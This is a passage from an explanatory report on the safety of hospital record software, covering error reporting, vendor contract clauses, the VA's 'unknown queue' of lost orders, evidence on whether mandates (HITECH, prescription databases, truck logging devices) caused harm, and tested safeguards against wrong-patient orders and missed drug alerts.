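The 51.9% consists mostly of errors that the pharmacists thought better software could have prevented (1,137 of the 1,308 cases). They found that the software had actively contributed to the error in only 171 cases, about 7% of all the reports.

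### Interpreting a rise in reports

A rise in reports may mean more harm or better reporting. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 errors a year and staff report 5% of them, or 50. The hospital then shortens its report form and fixes some badly designed screens. Errors fall by 20% to 800, but staff now report 10% of them, so reports rise by 60% to 80.

The severity of reported events can help show whether more errors are occurring or staff are reporting more of them. Staff are more likely to report a serious injury than a near miss, so a rise in reported near misses alone may well come from better reporting. It is more worrying if reports of serious injuries rise too. Reports are particularly hard to interpret during a software launch, because managers often urge staff to report every problem just as the software is creating new ones.

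Reports are therefore a poor measure of how often errors happen. They are much better for finding faults, because a single report can reveal one.

### Contracts that discouraged reporting

Ross Koppel, the sociologist who studied order entry and barcode workarounds, and the software designer David Kreda examined vendors' contracts. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009) describes terms that shifted liability from the vendor to the hospital and its clinicians, even when the software had contributed to an injury. Other terms restricted what customers could disclose about faults, so a hospital might break its contract by sending another hospital a screenshot of a dangerous screen.

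Vendors justified the liability terms with the idea of a "learned intermediary", a trained professional who stands between the product and the patient and should catch its mistakes. This is reasonable when the professional can see the mistake, as with the order for 39 tablets, but much less so when the software wrongly shows a doctor that an order has gone through. Vendors could also fairly say that hospitals customize the software and may introduce faults themselves. But a vendor that does not pay for injuries has less financial reason to look for their causes.

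The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, took up both problems in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2011). Its recommendations would have created a path from the ward to a federal investigator:

| Recommendation in 2011 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Vendors should let users share safety information, including screenshots | Congress restricted gag clauses in 2016, and a detailed rule followed in 2020 |
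| Vendors should have to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions, while users could report them voluntarily | No general duty on vendors |
| An independent federal body should investigate these events | Never created |
| A safety council should develop ways to assess and monitor the software | Officials published a plan for a national safety center in 2015, but Congress did not fund it |
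| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should prepare to regulate record software if progress was too slow | Congress excluded most record software from the FDA's definition of a medical device in 2016 |

One committee member, the physician Richard Cook, dissented because he wanted the FDA to regulate the software as a medical device immediately. In 2014 the government published the first versions of the safety guides that hospitals must now use to assess themselves. These self-assessments can improve the hospital that does them, but they don't warn other hospitals about a fault.

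Secrecy clauses remained in use after the recommendations. In 2015 the news outlet Politico obtained 11 contracts covering six large vendors, and all but one contained a clause that could keep wide areas of information confidential. These clauses don't prove that any vendor used them to silence anyone, but they may discourage a hospital's lawyers from approving a publication.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, vendors cannot get federal certification for their software if they prohibit or restrict customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experiences with it. The 2020 rule lets vendors place some limits on screenshots, for example to protect other companies' material, but gives broader protection to safety reports sent to government agencies and patient safety organizations. Vendors have some reason to comply because hospitals need certified software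 to avoid Medicare payment cuts. However, the condition does not ban hold-harmless clauses, and it does not help when nobody notices an error.

### The Veterans Affairs queue

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals for US military veterans. In 2018 it signed a $10 billion contract to replace its own record system with one from Cerner. The three children's hospitals had used Cerner's order-entry software. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022.

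Error reports from VA's rollout of its new electronic health record can be traced in unusual detail because VA's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), has access to internal records. The main account is VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022).

Doctors at the first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, had to choose a location from a drop-down menu when ordering a scan or a follow-up appointment. The software could not match some of these locations to the type of order. If a doctor picked one of them, the software accepted the order, showed it as successful and sent it to a list called the "unknown queue". The department that was supposed to do the work never received the order, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

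A senior VA health official compared this to a post office that hides undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it. Between October 2020 and June 2021, more than 11,000 orders went astray, including 8,531 for radiology. The first report came quickly, but the repairs did not:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2020 | Spokane begins using the software |
| October 28, 2020 | A radiology technician reports lost orders after patients ask about scans that nobody has scheduled |
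| October 29, 2020 | Cerner's help desk finds more than 2,000 lost orders |
| May 2021 | A national VA safety team arrives in Spokane |
| June 2021 | VA's health service begins checking patients for harm |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing unmatched locations from the menu |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for unmatched locations |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the stuck orders themselves |
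| June 23, 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders in the queue |

The vendor found the pattern within a day of the technician's report, but fixing the menu took about eleven months. In the meantime, a Cerner employee sent a daily list of stuck orders, and hospital staff canceled and re-entered each one. This workaround helped patients, but the software kept producing stuck orders.

The Spokane staff also reported many other problems. KHN's *Tech Glitches at One VA Site Raise Concerns About a Nationwide Rollout* describes tens of thousands of requests to Cerner for help. The national safety team identified 60 safety concerns and ranked the queue among the top three. By November 2021, VA's health service had reviewed 1,225 safety reports about the new software and had more than 2,000 left.

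Some people at Cerner had known about the queue long before the Spokane rollout. VA OIG found that customers had discussed problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014, and Cerner managers told the inspectors that every customer had one. The company later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor told the inspectors they had not known about the queue, and VA's program office could not supply the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

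### The dispute over harm

Clinicians in the VA's health service did 1,286 assessments and found 149 adverse events. They classified two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. One major case involved a homeless patient at risk of suicide whose follow-up psychiatric appointment was never scheduled. He later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him.

The total of 149 needs careful interpretation because it includes "minor" harm, which VA defines as involving no injury, no extended hospital stay and no increase in the level of care. By that definition, 54 of the events did more than minor harm. But the minor cases include a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment, and a review like this can easily miss the slow effects of such a delay. The inspectors did not independently check the health service's data.

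VA's deputy secretary accepted the inspector general's two recommendations but disputed much of the report. He blamed unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, such as data entry mistakes, and said VA and Cerner had developed the queue together. He also objected to counting the radiology orders and asked for a comparison with unfulfilled orders in the old system.

VA OIG rejected these points. The doctors had picked locations that the menu offered them, and the software had told them the order was successful. Radiology staff had to deal with each lost scan order, so the inspectors kept them in the count. The old system warned doctors when an order was invalid and would not let them sign it. The inspectors were right that VA did not need a comparison to decide to repair the queue, but a comparison would have helped judge whether patients were safer overall with the old system, which may have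 lost orders in other ways.

VA's managers also did not tell Congress about the harm. The health service had told senior leaders about it in late 2021. In April 2022 the head of the record program told Congress that they knew of no evidence that the system had harmed any patients. In June the same official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had counted 522 that morning. A single day's count can be far above the average, but the inspectors had also found 206 orders in May.

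### The pause and the restart

Case (2024), testifying for the VA inspector general, told a House subcommittee that VA leaders knew in 2021 that users were still having difficulty managing medications, yet introduced the software at four more medical centers. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA OIG, 2024) examined a year of safety reports from the hospital in Columbus, Ohio, to see whether known pharmacy problems had recurred there. Case testified that the problems had recurred.

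Oracle only partly repaired one of the pharmacy faults, in which the software attached wrong identification codes to some prescriptions. VA hospitals rely on these codes to check for drug interactions and allergies. Oracle corrected the codes for new mail-order prescriptions in April 2023, but the wrong codes stored since October 2020 remained, according to The Hospitalist. Shane (2024), in *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system*, reported that the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients might contain mistakes. This figure does not measure how many patients were harmed.

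VA stopped introducing the software at new hospitals in April 2023. Federal News Network's *Former VA EHR executive charged with accepting gifts from government contractors* (2026) reports that a later federal audit found 58% of users thought the software increased risks to patients. This figure measures opinion, though the opinions came from people who had used the software.

Rollouts resumed in April 2026. This time VA staggered the launches and planned to hire 400 extra staff, The Hospitalist reports. Oracle argued that the software had become much more reliable. Verma (2025), the head of Oracle's health business, told Congress that the software had met its target of 99.95% outage-free time in 25 of 29 months. That target allows about 22 minutes of outages in a 30-day month. Outage figures would not reveal a fault like the unknown queue, where orders were lost while the software was running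 normally.

Staff kept reporting problems before the restart. In December 2025, more than a dozen medical professionals told The Spokesman-Review and The Washington Post that many of the problems persisted. They described disappearing notes and wrong medication doses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears*. Verma replied that Oracle was proud to work with VA to finish the project, and a VA spokesperson blamed mismanagement by the previous administration.

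In November 2026 a former Oracle employee alleged that the company had laid her off for warning supervisors about safety. She also alleged that inadequate training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). Oracle cut tens of thousands of jobs that year, so the layoff alone is little evidence of why she was laid off. Dated copies of her warnings and a record of how her supervisors handled them would be much better evidence.

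At the time, VA and Oracle were defending the rollout against wider criticism. VA Secretary Doug Collins said the two latest launches, in Anchorage and Cleveland, had gone ahead with "no problems at all" (Will, 2026, *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify*). His deputy, Paul Lawrence, called people concerned about the Cleveland launch "luddites". In his Senate testimony, Oracle's co-chief executive, Mike Sicilia, emphasized the successful 2026 launches and blamed some of the rising costs on poor infrastructure inherited from Cerner (Telecare Aware, 2026, *TTA's Fall Follies*). None of these statements addresses the former employee's specific claims.

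The secretary's statement that there were "no problems" is also weak evidence so soon after a launch. In Spokane, VA did not start checking patients for harm from the queue until eight months after the software went live. An association of VA doctors and dentists asked for another pause and independent safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). The inspector general's office could do such reviews, but its independence is limited. President Donald Trump dismissed the inspector general, Mike Missal, and 16 others in January 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Trump ousts VA watchdog who flagged EHR safety risks*).

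### Counting errors that nobody reports

The inspectors could find the 522 orders by searching the queue, so they did not need anyone to report them. Software can find some other errors by searching its records for the traces they leave.

The best-known example detects orders placed for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues describe it in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013). A doctor who has opened the wrong chart often notices quickly, cancels the order and enters it again for the right person. The search looks for this sequence:

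1. A clinician enters an order for one patient.
2. The clinician withdraws it within ten minutes.
3. Within the next ten minutes, the same clinician enters the same order for a different patient.

To check which matches were errors, the researchers called clinicians soon afterward and asked what had happened. Of 223 matches, 170 (76.2%) were orders for the wrong patient. Applying this share to 2009 records from four New York hospitals gave an estimate of 5,246 wrong-patient orders that year, or about 14 a day. Doctors have little reason to report a mistake they corrected within minutes, so nearly all of these errors would be missing from safety reports.

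The method counts only errors that the doctor caught, but uncaught errors are more dangerous. Several trials have used it to test safeguards, which requires assuming that caught and uncaught errors rise and fall together. That is plausible for a safeguard that stops doctors from opening the wrong chart. The assumption fails for a safeguard that helps doctors notice the mistake after ordering, because they would withdraw more wrong orders and the count would rise even as patients became safer.

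Each kind of error also needs its own search. This one cannot find a wrong dose given to the right patient, or an order stuck in a queue. A hospital could find stuck orders by listing every scan still without an appointment after a few days. In Spokane, such a list might have revealed the problem before patients began asking about their scans.

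## Did the requirement itself cause harm, or only the software?

When the government requires a hospital to install software, the software, the rollout and the requirement all affect patients, and a before-and-after study measures only their combined effect. Pittsburgh's order-entry software might have led to just as many deaths if the hospital had installed it just as badly without being under pressure to use it. Software that halved drug injuries under a mandate might also have prevented more of them if the rollout had been less hurried.

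To measure the effect of the requirement alone, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the software the same. For example, they could take 200 hospitals with access to the same record system, require 100 chosen at random to use it by a certain date, let the rest choose, and compare injuries between the two groups. Nobody appears to have done this for electronic records. The closest evidence gives little sign that requiring the software made it more dangerous. But when officials required doctors to check a prescription database and truck drivers to carry electronic logs, some of the harm seems to have shifted to areas the rules did not cover.

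Comparing those who adopted early by choice with those who adopted late under a requirement is easier but less reliable. Suppose drug injuries fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 patient-days at hospitals that bought the software early, and from 10 to 9 at those that waited until they faced a penalty. The late hospitals may have improved less because the penalty caused rushed launches, or because they had less money and fewer technical staff and would have done no better had they adopted by choice. *Do electronic medical records improve diabetes quality in physician practices* (2013), a study of 557 Minnesota clinics, warns that comparing clinics at a single point in time may overstate the benefits of electronic records.

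### Did the payments speed up adoption?

HITECH is responsible for the effects of a hospital's software only if, without the law, the hospital would have installed it later or not at all. Researchers disagree about how often that was the case.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive the payments with 851 that could not, using data from 2008 to 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year after. At the ineligible hospitals, the figures were 0.1 and 3.3. The estimated effect of the payments is the difference between the two changes:

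(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year.

A study of physicians, published two years earlier, found a much smaller effect. Stephen Mennemeyer of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and his colleagues predicted how many physicians would have adopted electronic records without the payments. Actual adoption of any kind of electronic record may have been 7% above the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant, Healthcare Dive reports. The study, *Impact of the HITECH Act on Physicians Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, reports only weak evidence that the program had an effect.

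Their prediction came from the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread. If *F* is the share of physicians who already have the product, the share of the others who adopt it in a given year is

*p* + *qF*,

where *p* measures innovation (adopting without being influenced by others) and *q* measures imitation. Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.4. When 10% of physicians have electronic records, 5% of the holdouts adopt them that year. When 50% have them, 21% do. Adoption can therefore speed up a great deal without any payments.

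The hospital study may overstate the mandate's effect. The eligible hospitals were already further along in 2008, while the ineligible ones were barely starting, so the eligible hospitals may have been about to speed up anyway. That could account for some of the 7.8 points. The physician study may understate the mandate's effect. In *HITECH Act did not speed up electronic health record adoption as hoped* (Wyatt, 2015), Mennemeyer said that the imitation effect covers physicians who "mimic their peers' technology use or respond to mandates", so the model may attribute some of the mandate's effect to imitation. The study's data also end in 2013, before Medicare began cutting physicians' fees.

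A third estimate falls in between. David Dranove and colleagues found that the payments led one in five hospitals without electronic records to adopt them by 2011, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Without the payments, hospitals would have reached the same level by 2013. HITECH therefore probably sped up adoption at hospitals, but perhaps only by a couple of years. The evidence that it sped up adoption by physicians is weaker.

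### Outcomes at willing and unwilling hospitals

Care improved slightly when hospitals went from owning the software to using it as much as the government required, which is some evidence that the requirement itself did no harm. *Do Electronic Health Records Affect Quality of Care?* (Lin, Lin and Chen, 2019) followed 2,507 hospitals from 2011 to 2014 and measured how often each gave the recommended care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Adopting the software made no significant difference, but meeting the Stage 1 requirements added 0.43 percentage points, and meeting Stage 2 added another 0.19.

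The average score was already 97.9%, so a gain of 0.43 points is about a fifth of the remaining gap. The gains were larger at small and rural hospitals, which had been slow to adopt electronic records before HITECH. This counts somewhat against the idea that hospitals required to adopt the software benefit less from it. However, hospitals chose when to meet each stage, and those already making wider efforts to improve care might have met it sooner, which could explain some of the gains. The study also measured whether patients got the right treatment, not whether the software injured them.

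The effect may be different when doctors are reluctant. *Meaningful Use Makes Lower Adverse Drug Rates A Reality*, by White and Murphy, describes a government-funded study of Florida hospitals in 2010. The study linked physicians' support for the required medication functions to a 52% reduction in adverse drug events. Where physicians objected, these events were up 14%. This appears to be strong evidence against forcing software on unwilling doctors.

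But all the data came from a single year, so the percentages seem to reflect differences between hospitals rather than changes over time. Doctors may also have objected because their hospital's software was bad, in which case the software could have caused both the objections and the injuries. Hospitals with strong physician resistance had an adverse drug event rate of 1.61%, slightly below the 1.72% at hospitals that had adopted none of the functions.

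The clearest test of pressure in the clinical literature is a trial of bonuses by Andrew Ryan and colleagues. They studied 143 medical practices that had introduced electronic records, randomly assigning 71 to receive feedback on their quality of care plus bonuses for four measures of heart care, and 72 to receive only the feedback. According to the Cato Institute article, the practices with bonuses did better on the four rewarded measures and worse on four unrewarded ones. Both groups had electronic records, so the software cannot explain the difference. The bonuses seem to have drawn attention away from unrewarded care. HITECH's payments might have had the same effect, but they rewarded use of the software rather than particular treatments, so the result does not apply to them directly.

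### A database that was first optional, then required

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, so that a doctor can see whether a patient is already getting opioids from several other doctors. Between 2007 and 2013, many states set up databases that doctors could choose to consult. Ten states required doctors to check the database in certain circumstances, and nine of them already had one before the requirement. This is unusually close to the ideal comparison, because the obligation changed while the tool stayed much the same.

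Few doctors used prescription drug monitoring databases when checking them was optional. In Florida, fewer than one in ten had created a login after a year. When New York began requiring checks in 2013, daily searches rose from under 400 to over 40,000. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, found that optional databases had no effect on signs of opioid misuse, while required checks reduced the share of Medicare patients with opioid prescriptions from five or more prescribers by 8% and the share using five or more pharmacies by over 15%. *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse* reports a similar contrast between optional and required checks in admissions for addiction treatment.

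The tool became useful only once people were required to use it. Whether patients were safer is much less clear. Buchmueller and Carey found no significant change in opioid poisonings, and patients in states with required checks got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states. KC, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic*, estimated that required checks cut opioid prescriptions by 6.1% but raised heroin deaths by 50.1%, or 6.37 per million people a year. They think patients who lost their prescriptions turned to heroin.

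The heroin estimate could be too high. Illicit fentanyl, which dealers often mix into heroin, was spreading at different speeds in different states, and comparing states would not fully remove its effect. But other researchers found the same kind of substitution after states introduced databases of any kind, optional or required. *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (NBER, 2022) estimates that deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7% while total opioid deaths stayed the same. A study of prescriptions alone would have missed the harm, because it happened outside the doctor's office.

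### Electronic logs for truck drivers

Federal rules let a truck driver work up to 14 hours a day and drive for at most 11 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The limits are meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made the records easy to falsify. From December 18, 2017, nearly all trucks had to carry an electronic logging device, whose records are much harder to falsify. The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

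In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the effects of requiring trucking companies to use electronic logging devices. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years before the deadline, so it changed little for them. The researchers compared eight of these carriers with smaller ones, most of which had waited until they had to comply.

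The researchers gave the raw changes by carrier size in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*:

| | One truck | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before, 6.0% under strict enforcement | Fell | Almost no change |
| Unsafe driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Up by a similar amount | Slight fall, not significant |

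In the later analysis, which used the comparison group, one-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers and may have risen. Andrew Balthrop, one of the researchers, has said the extra speeding probably caused more crashes, but the published paper is more cautious. A separate study by Elking (2022) found no reduction in road deaths.

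Drivers had a reason to speed because most earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to spend 12 hours at the wheel, averaging 60 miles per hour, covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours, he has to average about 65. Delays at a loading dock make this worse because they use up part of his 14-hour day. Criminologists use the term "offense displacement" for cases where people commit more of one offense when the authorities watch another more closely.

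Fewer tired drivers should still have meant fewer crashes, but fatigue is only fairly weakly linked to fatal truck crashes, while unsafe driving is linked to them much more strongly. Drivers who broke the hours limit may also have been especially careful, because a crash while over the limit could have serious legal consequences for them.

Carriers that adopted the devices voluntarily seemed to do better. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), a study for the federal trucking regulator, found that trucks with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes than trucks without them. This may not conflict with the result from Scott and colleagues, who counted the serious crashes that must be reported to the government. The FMCSA study had too few of those crashes to detect a difference and drew mostly on large carriers, so it is weak evidence that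 the devices help only when carriers choose them.

The trucking case is a limited guide to hospitals. A logging device doesn't help a driver drive, whereas order-entry software can catch an overdose even if the doctor resents using it. Doctors slowed down by software don't usually lose pay, though they may still have to rush their other patients. The trucking mandate also made an old limit on working hours much harder to evade. If inspectors had found a way to catch false paper logs, drivers might have sped up just as much without the device. Barcode scanning is the closer parallel to trucking, because it records whether nurses follow a rule, and managers can penalize those who don't.

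### Arguments for and against compulsion

Supporters of mandates point to the mismatched incentives that slowed adoption before HITECH. A hospital gains little from being the first to adopt records it can exchange, so each may wait for the others, even though all would be better off if everyone adopted them. Adler-Milstein thinks such market failures justify wider use of government incentives.

Waiting for volunteers can also take a long time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety first petitioned for automatic truck logs more than 29 years before the government issued the rule, according to its *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). Some faults appear only when the software is in use. Bates's hospital could count the errors from its potassium chloride screen only after doctors had used it to order potassium.

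The Cato Institute article, by contrast, argues that the shared benefits were mostly hypothetical, because many of the records hospitals bought under HITECH could not exchange data. The payments' expiry date also encouraged hospitals to buy hard-to-use products quickly, which gave vendors less reason to improve them. Once a hospital has trained thousands of staff on one system, replacing it is slow and expensive.

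A deadline is costly because it takes away the chance to wait and see. Suppose a hospital thinks a new system has a 60% chance of preventing 10 injuries a year and a 40% chance of causing 10. If it has to buy now and cannot switch later, it can expect to prevent

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

injuries a year, or 10 over five years. If it can watch other hospitals for a year and then buy the system only if it works, it can expect to prevent 6 a year for the remaining four years, or 24 in total. The deadline costs it 14 prevented injuries, even though the system is worth buying on average.

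This calculation holds only if another hospital goes first. If they all wait, nobody learns anything and the expected gain is zero. The calculation is therefore a much better argument for requiring or paying some hospitals to start early than for giving every hospital the same deadline.

Two of the article's complaints about HITECH also partly conflict. One is that the payments locked hospitals into immature software, and the other is that they brought adoption forward by at most two years. If the second is right, most hospitals got software at most about two years less mature than what they would have bought anyway. Two years could still matter a great deal to a hospital that would have used the time to prepare, as Stanford did.

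## Which safeguards reduced harm in healthcare?

The best-tested safeguard in clinical software makes doctors enter a few details about the patient before they can order anything. In a randomized trial, it cut near misses involving the wrong patient by about 40%. But like most studies of safeguards, the trial did not count injuries. Other studies counted errors or measured a step in the process, such as whether an alert appeared when it should have. The evidence on which safeguards prevent mistakes is therefore much better than the evidence on which prevent harm.

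### Confirming the patient's identity

A doctor who has the wrong chart open can write a sensible order for the wrong person. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested two ways to prevent this. From December 2010 to June 2011, they randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups, one of which ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, clinicians in the second group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when the order screen opened and clicked once to confirm, while those in the third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age to unlock the screen.

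A near miss was an order that a clinician withdrew and soon placed again for another patient. Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the odds of a near miss were 16% lower when clinicians had to click to confirm the patient's identity than when there was no check (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and 40% lower when they had to re-enter identifying details (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71).

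Clicking to confirm the patient's identity probably did less than entering the patient's details because a doctor can click out of habit, just as doctors dismiss alerts. A doctor who has to enter the details may well enter those of the patient she has in mind, which won't match the chart if she has opened the wrong one.

Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). In a later trial, roughly 90 of every 100,000 ordering sessions included a near miss of this kind. Preventing 40% of them would avoid 36 near misses, at a cost of

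100,000 × 6.6 seconds ≈ 183 hours,

or about five hours of clinicians' time for each one. That is expensive if re-entry prevents only the errors in the count, since doctors caught all of those themselves within ten minutes. It could easily be worth it if re-entry prevents a similar share of the errors that nobody catches, but the trial could not measure that.

Other researchers have tested similar or cheaper safeguards against wrong-patient orders:

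| Safeguard | Type of study | Change in wrong-patient orders | Cost in clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of at least 2.5 seconds to confirm identity | Before and after, five emergency departments | Down 30% | 2.1 minutes per shift |
| Re-entry of initials and birth year | Before and after, one emergency department | Down 35% | About 4 to 6 seconds per session |
| Patient's photograph in the chart | Orders with and without photographs, one children's hospital system | Odds 40% lower | None when ordering |
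| Newborns listed as "Wendysgirl" instead of "Babygirl" | Before and after, one newborn intensive care unit | Odds 36% lower | None when ordering |

Each error prevented by the pause took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which is also the source of the other figures for the pause. That is less than the estimate for re-entry, partly because doctors in emergency departments place orders for the wrong patient more often.

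None of these four studies was randomized. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and the circumstances of each order. Still, doctors may be in a hurry when a patient arrives too sick to be photographed, and that could also lead to errors. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered about 2.6 million orders, also linked photographs to fewer wrong-patient orders.

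A safeguard that adds no time to ordering needs less evidence to justify adopting it, because little is lost if it doesn't work. Columbia University reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns since January 2019.

### Limiting the number of open records

Some safeguards that sound sensible make no measurable difference. In 2016, a federal safety guide recommended that the software show only one patient record at a time, because clinicians had told researchers that after an interruption they sometimes placed an order in the wrong open record (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, 2026).

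*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman et al., 2019) tested whether limiting clinicians to one open patient record reduced wrong-patient orders. The trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system to software that allowed either one open record or up to four. It ran from October 2015 to April 2017 and covered 12 million orders. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group, a difference that was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20).

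The limit often changed nothing, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their ordering sessions. This could have hidden a benefit, but error rates were also nearly the same in the emergency departments, where clinicians allowed four records had several open in 65.5% of sessions (157.8 errors per 100,000 sessions with the limit and 161.3 without it).

The emergency department result can be used to estimate how dangerous extra open records could be. Suppose they make a wrong-patient order *k* times as likely, and the limit removes that extra risk completely. The limit would then multiply the error rate by

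1 / (0.345 + 0.655*k*).

If extra records doubled the risk, the error rate would fall to 0.60 times its former level. The confidence interval for the emergency departments was 0.83 to 1.20, so the trial rules out a doubling of risk but not an increase of up to about 30%.

The limit also had drawbacks. Weatherford and colleagues cite research in which clinicians subject to such limits described using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. Clinicians thought the limit made them less efficient, although EHRIntelligence's *Restricted EHR Configuration Does Not Improve Clinician Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that measured efficiency did not change. The revised federal guide dropped the recommendation.

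### Testing live software with dangerous orders

A hospital can find out whether its alerts work by entering orders that ought to trigger them. The Leapfrog Group, which also sets the 95% target for barcode scanning, runs a test of this kind. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The hospital enters made-up patients into its live software, complete with diagnoses and laboratory results.
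2. A clinician orders specified drugs for them and records every warning or block that appears.
3. The hospital reports the responses to Leapfrog and immediately gets a score, which is the share of dangerous orders that triggered a warning or a block.

Nearly all the dangerous orders in Leapfrog's test come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes safe orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on these or take longer than six hours to finish. Most hospitals finish in two or three hours.

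| Type of check | Average score in 2009 | Average score in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced, such as whether the drug suits the patient's diagnosis or laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |

In 2018, nine years after HITECH, about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning. Hospitals did best on drug allergies, a check that the federal payment rules required, averaging 98.4%. But they had already scored 92.9% in 2009, before the payments began. On drugs that were unsafe for the patient's diagnosis, they scored only 33.2% in 2018.

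These averages come from hospitals that volunteered for the test, which are probably more interested in safety than other hospitals. The number taking the test also grew from 157 to 1,812, so some of the change may reflect a different mix of hospitals rather than better software.

Many potentially fatal orders got through as well. In Leapfrog's 2015 survey, 13% of them triggered no alert, according to Healthcare Dive.

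Most of the missed warnings seem to result from how hospitals set up the software. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug warnings, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%, and on average they missed about 19% of the potentially fatal orders. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

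Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, which benefits from a finding that its product works well until hospitals change it. The 94% is a poor goal for a hospital, because the study did not measure how many useless alerts doctors would see with everything switched on. But the variation between hospitals is hard to dismiss, because scores on the 2024 test ranged from 26% to 89% in one health system whose 16 hospitals all used the same record system and drug database.

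### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

The main evidence that the Leapfrog score matters to patients is a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues, which compared hospitals' scores with their rates of preventable drug injury. Classen and colleagues say it found four fewer injuries per 100 admissions for every five-point rise in the score, while Co and colleagues cite a relative reduction of 43%.

The 43% is too large to be the effect of the alerts alone. The national average rose by 11.7 points between 2009 and 2018. If each five points really prevented 43% of the remaining injuries, the total reduction would have been

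1 − 0.57^(11.7/5) ≈ 73%.

The score is a good measure of whether the alerts appear, but only rough evidence of whether patients are safer, because high-scoring hospitals are probably also better at other things, such as pharmacist review.

Publishing the results seems to make hospitals improve their scores. In 2017 Leapfrog gave hospitals that scored at least 50% the label "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards". Those between 30% and 50% got "Substantial Demonstration", a lower grade despite its positive name. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) compared hospitals just above and just below the 50% cutoff, which should be much alike apart from the label.

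Over the next year, hospitals just below the cutoff improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those just above it (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8). In a simpler model using all 1,183 hospitals, the difference was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.9). The improvement was clear only for the basic checks, perhaps because hospitals can switch those on quickly.

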